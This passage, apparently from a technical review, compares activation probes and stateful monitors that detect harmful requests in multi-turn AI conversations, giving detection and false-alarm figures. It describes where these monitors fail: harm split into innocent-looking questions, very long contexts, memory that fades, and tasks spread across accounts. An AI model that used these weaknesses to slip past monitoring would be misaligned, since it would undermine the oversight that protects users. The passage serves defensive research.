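To find out whether chunk labels help, the researchers trained otherwise identical monitors with one label per chunk or one per session (they call a recorded session a trace). These are the results for one of three learning rates, all of which gave the same pattern. The measure resembles AUROC, but covers only thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless examples:

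| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful assistance | Finding sessions that contain harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.943 |
| One per session | 0.654 | 0.624 | 0.960 |

Session labels are slightly better for deciding whether a session contains harm, but much worse for locating the harm within it. The location matters if the service wants to stop one answer and let the rest of the session continue.

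With a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the full monitor caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the test data and flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that read the text, caught 72.7% of the chunks and flagged 5.85% of harmless sessions. With a stricter threshold that flagged about 1% of harmless sessions, the monitor caught 65.0% of the chunks.

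Most of the chunks the monitor wrongly flagged came from sessions that were harmful elsewhere. It flagged 21.0% of the harmless chunks in those sessions, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless ones. Its memory may keep the score high after the harm has passed, so a user who had threatened Alex might later set off an alarm with an innocent request. However, Alfano and colleagues inspected some of these chunks and thought many contained harm the labelling model had missed.

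A version without memory, which scored each token from its own activation, caught 83.3% of harmful chunks, about ten percentage points fewer than the version with memory. It also flagged slightly fewer harmless chunks. For whole sessions, the detection rates were much closer, at 92.7% of harmful sessions without memory and 94.1% with it. Beam's activations may already carry forward most of the necessary context, or many harmful sessions may include at least one request that is harmful by itself. The test data don't include the matched cells that would distinguish these explanations.

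This monitor and the alternatives all became less accurate as more text preceded a chunk. Only 29 sessions had chunks with 128,000 or more tokens before them, and long sessions also differed in content, so length may not be the cause. The monitor flagged 0.56% of a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some with about a million tokens. Two simpler probes each flagged more of the sessions longer than 128,000 tokens than the monitor did, but the margins of error were wide.

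Alerts also have to come in time. An alert about Alex's hours would be useless if the model had already answered. In 56% of harmful sessions, the first alert came within the first harmful chunk. It came earlier in 10% and later in 28%, and the other 6% had no alert.

### Following the model's state from turn to turn

In *NeuroFilter*, Das and Fioretto (2026) try to detect privacy violations from how a model's activations change during a conversation. After each user message, they record the activation at one token and subtract the previous turn's activation. They call the difference the *activation velocity*. A linear probe scores each difference, and the filter adds up the scores and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

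This total depends only on the first and latest activations, because the intermediate values always cancel. Suppose the activations over four turns extend by 1, 4, 2 and 5 along the probe's direction. The changes are +3, −2 and +3, which add up to 4, the same as the last value minus the first (5 − 1). Das and Fioretto acknowledge that the total doesn't retain the path. At test time, NeuroFilter is therefore a linear probe on the latest activation with a correction for where the conversation started. If the latest activation no longer reflects a threat from the second turn, adding up the changes can't recover it.

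In the main multi-turn test, an AI agent is allowed to tell an insurance agent about a patient's policy and current conditions, but not about other medical matters. Across three models, the filter caught every attack within three turns and raised few false alarms. But there were only 40 test conversations. If half were harmless, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 14% even if the filter raised no false alarms on those 20. Each conversation had 20 turns, so catching every attack by the third suggests that the attackers' opening messages were already recognizable as attacks. If so, this is a weak test of whether the filter can detect combinations whose parts appear far apart in a conversation.

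A harder test used 900 conversations, half of which split a harmful request into questions that look harmless on their own. Accuracy on the held-out conversations exceeded 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%. This suggests the model's activations contain some information about where the questions are leading, but an error rate near 10% would produce far too many false alarms on ordinary traffic.

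NeuroFilter also doesn't have to combine the type of information with the recipient. In the insurance test, the recipient is always an insurance agent, so the probe can succeed by recognising forbidden subjects. Das and Fioretto built another filter by adding up separate probes for those subjects, and it reached 98% accuracy at its best layer. The direction for violations in the insurance scenario was nearly perpendicular to the one for a scheduling scenario. An operator would therefore need a probe for each context and have to choose the right one, so the context half of the combination would come from the operator rather than the model.

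### How long to remember

A memory of detected parts becomes less reliable as a conversation grows. Suppose that 1% of messages in harmless conversations set off a hostility detector and 2% set off a detector for questions about someone's schedule, independently of each other. The simplest rule raises an alarm if both parts have ever appeared. A stricter rule clears its memory every ten messages. Another keeps everything but requires both parts to concern the same person, here one of 20 people whom the user mentions equally often. The false-alarm rates are:

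| Messages in the conversation | Both parts ever appeared | Memory cleared every ten messages | Both parts about the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| 200 | 85% | 30% | 29% |

The simplest rule eventually raises an alarm in nearly every long conversation, because an angry remark about a landlord and a later question about a dentist's opening hours are enough to trigger it. Clearing the memory reduces these false alarms, but the monitor then misses a threat in message 8 followed by a question in message 12. Checking the person avoids this problem and works better in the shorter conversations.

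In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found a similar problem in a probe for cyber misuse. The probe has 20 heads, each of which learns its own pattern. It adds up the highest score that each head reaches anywhere in the prompt, so these scores can come from unrelated passages. It flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts but 82% of harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averaged over all tokens flagged only 0.5% of the long harmless prompts but missed 99% of the long prompts that contained an attack. A third probe, which scored every ten-token window and kept the highest result, flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts and missed 3% of the long prompts that contained an attack.

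Like Anthropic's probe, this one relies on attention to connect different messages. It missed 26% of conversations that became malicious over several turns and flagged 11% of similar harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text, missed 14% of the malicious conversations but flagged 20% of the harmless ones. The malicious conversations ended with explicit requests, so a monitor could catch them without combining information from different messages.

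A monitor needs even more memory when someone divides a task between several accounts. The system in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) groups similar conversations and stores the most suspicious ones. When several moderately suspicious conversations accumulate in a group, a language model reads them together and judges whether they belong to one harmful plan, which can rule out coincidences. In simulated traffic, the system caught attacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that judged each conversation separately, and added almost no delay to about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, perhaps because more unrelated conversations were grouped together.

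### What an alert shows

If a monitor raises an alarm at "When does Alex leave work?", a reviewer who sees only that sentence will probably dismiss the alarm. The reviewer also needs to see the threat.

GAVEL can provide this because its rules specify the elements that trigger them. Brown and colleagues' system collects the related conversations so a reviewer can read the evidence, but it doesn't label the individual parts. The other systems give only scores. Alfano and colleagues' monitor and Anthropic's probe score every token, which shows where the harm occurs but not which earlier message made a later one harmful. Anthropic's second-stage classifier adds only another score. NeuroFilter gives one score per turn, and Kramár and colleagues' probes give one per prompt.

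An operator could look for the missing part by rerunning the conversation, leaving out a different earlier message each time. If the score drops when the threat is left out but hardly changes when other messages are, the alarm depended on the threat. This takes one run per message, which is practical for the few conversations that raise an alarm. As with ablating latents, removing one message may have no effect if the user made the threat twice, so the operator may have to remove both messages.
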